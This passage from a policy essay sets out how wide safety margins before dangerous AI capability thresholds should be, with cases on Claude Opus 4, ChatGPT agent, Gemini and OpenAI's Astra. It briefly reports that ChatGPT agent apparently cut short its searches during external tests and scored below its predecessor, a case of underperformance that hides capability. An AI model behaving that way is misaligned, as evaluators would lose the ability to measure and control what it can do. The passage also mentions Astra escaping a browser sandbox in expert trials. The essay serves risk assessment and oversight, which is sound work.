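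Limits borrowed from other industries would be far stricter. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. With h at 1%, the loosest of these limits allows a p of 0.01% and the strictest a p of one in a billion. Under the exponential tail, the margins would be 14 and 27 doublings, or about four and eight years of growth. No record of past errors could support an extrapolation that far. A developer under such a limit would do better to keep safeguards on all its capable models, which lowers h, than to look for the right margin.

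The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards in a rocket launch, but later replaced this with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Similarly, a developer that tests for three dangers and accepts a 3% chance of missing at least one can allow about a 1% chance of missing each.

Many regulators also require that risk below the absolute limit be "as low as reasonably practicable". Companies must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means tenfold, this rule has the same effect as multiplying L by ten, which widens the margin in the example from 8.8 doublings to 11.3.

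### Can anyone put numbers on this?

Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risk as the main argument against risk thresholds. Estimation is difficult because the worst outcomes are rare or unforeseen, and because knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about likely attackers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the company's scenarios for automated AI research too abstract, uncertain and novel to model numerically, and says Google set the thresholds for them by holistic judgement.

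The objection is serious, because a tenfold mistake in L is easy to make and, with an exponential tail, moves the margin by 2.6 doublings, or about ten months. But a developer that declines to estimate L is still implicitly assuming a ratio of L to c when it picks a percentage. In the example, choosing 5% amounts to assuming that L is 22 times c, and choosing 1% amounts to assuming that it is 111 times c. If the developer's staff believe the true ratio is in the thousands, they can tell that 5% is too high without a precise estimate.

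Explicit numbers also tempt assessors to underestimate risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps towards the harm, so that no single person controls the result. They recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For instance, crossing one might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

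They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits. The formula supports this, because a company bears much of c, while most of L falls on other people. A company that counts only a tenth of L will choose a margin 2.6 doublings too small. It makes sense for a public body to set R or L and for the developer to estimate E and G, which it knows best.

### When a wider margin stops paying

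At the best margin of 8.8 doublings, the expected loss from late action is about $42 million. One more doubling would cost $38 million and cut that loss by $25 million. One fewer doubling would save $38 million and add $62 million to the expected loss.

The next table uses the same calculation to estimate the value of the alternatives, with the exponential tail and L at 100 times c. It excludes the cost of making each improvement.

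| Change | Best margin | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 doublings | |
| Safeguards ready in advance (exposure of 7 months instead of 9) | 8.1 doublings | $25 million |
| Tests every three months instead of six | 7.8 doublings | $37 million |
| Better elicitation (typical gap of 2x instead of 5x, half the spread) | 7.0 doublings | $66 million |
| All three | 5.3 doublings | $133 million |

Better elicitation ranks first here, and $66 million would pay for many test runs. But the table undervalues safeguards prepared in advance, because they also shorten the delay if a model turns out to be dangerous without warning. A developer that has had time to refine its filters also blocks fewer harmless requests, which lowers c.

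Selective access lowers c too. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to weigh what defenders gain from a model's hacking skills. If a developer can restrict a model to trusted defenders, acting early sacrifices much less, and a wider margin becomes worth having.

### Claude Opus 4: too close to rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections without establishing that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

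The most direct evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4 system card that the control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53x. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8x was acceptable and that 5x or more would add significant risk.

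The result was inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic still judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one, since each group had only 8 to 10 people and Anthropic gives both averages as ± 13 points. If the control group's true average was 20%, the uplift was above 3x, and at 12% it was above 5x.

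Other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considered scores under 50% reassuring and scores over 80% alarming. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, slightly fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical error.

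Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had expected since its previous model that it might soon need these measures, and that acting early gave it time to refine them. Anthropic accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

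The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70x, and Anthropic concluded that it did not meet the ASL-3 threshold. This conclusion was less cautious than it looks, because the figure depends on the same control group and the participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable.

In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, a successor to Opus 4, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not with novel ones, and kept ASL-3 protections in place. The precaution it took with Opus 4 in 2025 therefore put these safeguards in place at most 14 months before Anthropic judged that its models needed them.

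### ChatGPT agent: small steps that add up

Two months after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse and carry out tasks online, as High in biology. The High level means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. The *ChatGPT agent* system card gives the reason for the classification: earlier models were already on the verge of reaching the High level, and several small gains could together move a model past the threshold.

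The test results were indeed only slightly better. The model did no better than its predecessors on questions about virology experiments. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions chosen to reward searching the literature, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that it could greatly help graduate students but that a complete beginner would still lack laboratory skills.

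One part of the outside testing shows how easily E can arise. During two of SecureBio's tests, the model apparently stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's, so someone who saw only those scores would have concluded that capability had declined.

In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu described the resulting safeguards, which included refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. OpenAI then made the same decision for the reasoning model in its *GPT-5* release, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI was right to judge the accumulated gain in capability and not just the latest step.

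### Gemini: alert thresholds reached, critical levels not

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached Google's alert threshold for hacking in 2025, and Google then confirmed that neither model was at the critical level. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had passed the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

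Gemini 3 Pro reached the hacking alert threshold again in November 2025. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set and none of the 13 in a newer set. Neither result helps much in estimating how far the model is from the critical level. The older set can barely measure further improvement, since only one challenge remains unsolved. On the newer set, a model with a success rate of up to 20% would still have at least a 5% chance of failing all 13 challenges.

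Google kept its safeguards in place and continued testing. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's document, the next version also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. ConductAtlas adds that Google ran extra hacking tests on that version because its predecessor had reached the alert threshold.

### Astra: a doubt that proved right

In the clearest case, in August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments, and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and evaluation.

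OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

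If OpenAI had waited for proof, people inside the company would have spent another three and a half weeks using a critically capable model under weaker security. The precaution was a small burden by comparison, because OpenAI would have needed the same measures in September anyway.

OpenAI's later precautions were more disruptive. It delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model that September as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026). In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a wider margin would not have stopped the remaining 8.5%.

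### Tests that come late or are too easy

Even a test run on schedule can miss capability gains, because the model may change between the test and release. Google ran its full weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then checked that the final version was not materially more capable and ran some limited extra tests as a precaution. This approach is reasonable, but any gain too small to count as material still uses up some of the margin.

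Releases can also come faster than full assessments. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google was giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next frontier model, with stronger hacking abilities. At that pace, if analysis and safeguards take three months, as in the earlier example, the next two or three models will arrive before work on the first is finished.

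Outsiders can check the timing of tests only if companies publish promptly. British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but until it is published, outsiders can't tell whether they were.

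OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was not a frontier model, because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests (Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* describes the dispute). This is a fair defence if the stronger models had passed their own assessments and were also stronger at the dangerous tasks, but general test scores don't establish the second condition.

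A test that every recent model passes is easy to spot. Anthropic set its limit on one virology test at the average expert score of 22.1%, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded, so Opus 4's result could not rule anything out. On a related set of virology questions, even OpenAI's much older GPT-4o scored above the average human. Once the easy tests are no longer informative, the decision rests on small trials and expert opinion. These have much larger errors, so the margin should grow accordingly. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world. Ho and Berg (2025) raise that question about the whole field in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

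### Moving the alert threshold

Google's current framework allows the company to change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, as long as the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. There is a good case for this, because if a careful investigation shows that the alert went off far too early, keeping the threshold where it is wastes effort and teaches staff to ignore the alert.

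Even a good margin produces mostly false alarms, and the danger is that developers will respond by narrowing it. If a margin has a 5% exceedance probability, a model that has just reached the alert threshold has a 95% chance of staying below the dangerous threshold until the developer has acted on the next assessment. A false alarm is therefore almost no evidence that the margin is too wide. Suppose the tail is exponential and a developer starts with a margin that has a 1% exceedance probability. Narrowing the margin by one doubling after each false alarm raises that probability to 2.5% after the first and 6% after the second, although the developer has learned nothing about E or G.

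Something similar may have happened with Gemini. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons under Google's old framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the September 2025 version, although it did better than Deep Think on one public set of biology tests and about equally well on another. Google says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards in this area regardless. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that the company sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The new version may well be an improvement, but because the standard changed between the two models, it is unclear whether the model or the standard explains the different result. Google could have settled this by reporting Gemini 3 Pro's result under both versions.

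Such changes would be easier to trust if the developer applied a new alert threshold only to later models and based the change on measured values of E and G instead of on the alarm itself. Announcing the change also helps. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the framework's April 2026 version was the first without a press release, though Google DeepMind did describe it in an addition to an older blog post.

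### Pressure from competitors

Competition raises c, because a delay costs more when customers can go elsewhere, and a higher c justifies a smaller margin by the company's own accounting. Under Google's framework, competitors' models also affect the estimate of harm. Google reasons that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

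That reasoning is correct for each model considered alone. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies extend it to models they only expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Google answers that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

That is an argument for common rules, not for smaller margins. A margin that shrinks just before a release, without new data on elicitation or growth, is a warning sign. A regulator could remove much of the temptation to shrink margins by fixing p at the same value for every developer, so that none gains an advantage by choosing a higher one.
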